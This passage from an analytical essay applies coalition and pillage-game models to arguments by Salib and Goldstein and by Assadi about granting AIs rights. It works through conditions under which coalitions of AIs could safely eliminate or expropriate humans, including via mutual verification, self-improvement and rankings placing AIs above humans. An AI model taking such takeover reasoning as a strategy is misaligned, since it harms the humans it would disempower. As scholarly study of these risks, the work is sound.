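They limit their claim to AIs that are strong enough to threaten humans but would still risk heavy losses in a war. Humans could try to keep those losses high, for instance by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. A much stronger AI could win with almost no losses, and rights would not hold it back.

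Rights could also help AIs become that strong, because AIs could use their earnings to buy weapons or improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and take away their rights if they did. They also argue, from the prisoner's dilemma they start with, that conflict is nearly certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. But if humans could keep control of AIs without a war, granting AIs rights might create a new danger.

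### When the strong need a weak partner

None of these writers uses pillage games or the ruling-coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, so applying those results to the dispute is an inference. In that model, agents fear being next only if removing someone would leave them exposed. Suppose humans have power 0.2 and there are three groups of AIs, named as in Assadi's example:

| Power of A, B and C | Ruling coalition | Humans' share |
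|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 4 and 5 | Humans and all three AI groups | 2% |
| 1.1, 4 and 5 | The three AI groups | 0 |
| 0.7, 4 and 5 | C alone | 0 |

In the first row, A and B have a combined power of 4.9 and can't hold off C without the humans. If they helped to remove the humans, C would eliminate them next, as Assadi argues. In the second row, A is slightly stronger, so A and B can hold off C without the humans. They could safely remove the humans, even though A is still much weaker than B and C. In the third row, C can defeat all the others combined.

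Humans are therefore safe only if A and B fall short of C's power by no more than 0.2, the humans' own power. Assadi expects many AIs of different abilities, but that doesn't guarantee this condition is met. In the pillage game with two equally strong rivals and a powerless third agent, the rivals likewise divide everything between themselves.

The same model supports the view that AIs needn't all take the same side. Suppose three AIs have powers 1, 1.01 and 1.02, and humans have 0.1. The two weaker AIs form a ruling coalition with the humans and exclude the strongest AI. Each of the two gets about 47 percent, compared with about a third if the three AIs ruled together. They prefer the humans to the strongest AI because humans can claim only a small share. They also need a third member, since the stronger of the two would otherwise eliminate the weaker.

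This would change if those two AIs could make binding promises. Once each could verify that the other wouldn't betray it, they could drop the humans and take about half each. Verification would also put humans at risk in the first row of the table. In the second row, the AIs can safely drop the humans even if they can't verify each other's intentions at all. So Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't always depend on AIs being good at verification. The fear of being next protects humans only if AIs are bad at verification and need humans to keep the balance.

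This test covers only half of Assadi's argument. Acemoglu and colleagues' model has no production, so it can't represent AIs that spare humans to avoid making others work and invest less.

### What a law could add

Where humans aren't needed for the balance of power, a shared law might still protect them by changing what everyone expects. In Salib and Goldstein's game with repeated trade, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Each side wants to trade if the other will, and to attack if the other will. Their payoffs imply how confident each side must be that the other won't attack:

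| Rounds of trade expected | Total value of trade | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate. This signal matters most when trade is only slightly better than attack. It matters little when trade is much better, and it can't help when trade is worse.

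Pillage games suggest a similar limit on what law can do. MacKenzie and colleagues describe a game with two stable sets, where a law could settle which one everyone expects. But when power is wealth, no law or shared expectation would stop an agent with more than half the wealth from taking the rest. A law can help agents settle on one of the outcomes they would uphold anyway, but any other outcome needs an enforcer.

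The wording of the law also matters. In Rubinstein and Yildiz's civilized jungle, the strong may take only what they can justify by an accepted ranking. If AIs added a ranking without ties that placed every AI above every human, humans would lose anything that a stronger AI wanted, even if all the other rules stayed in place.

AIs would probably adopt such a ranking more readily if the distinction were clear and useful to them. Assadi argues that denying rights to all AIs would give them a common cause, and compares this with slave revolts. After Haiti's revolution, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. A method of verification that worked for every AI and no human would also strengthen the distinction. Large differences among AIs would weaken it, and so would organisations whose human and AI members depend on each other against rivals.

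How humans hold their property could also matter. If it were all in separate reserves or special accounts, AIs could abolish those without affecting their own holdings. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies under the same rules, a seizure would be more likely to alarm AI shareholders. Shared ownership would protect humans less if the share register recorded which owners were human, because AIs could then cancel only those shares.
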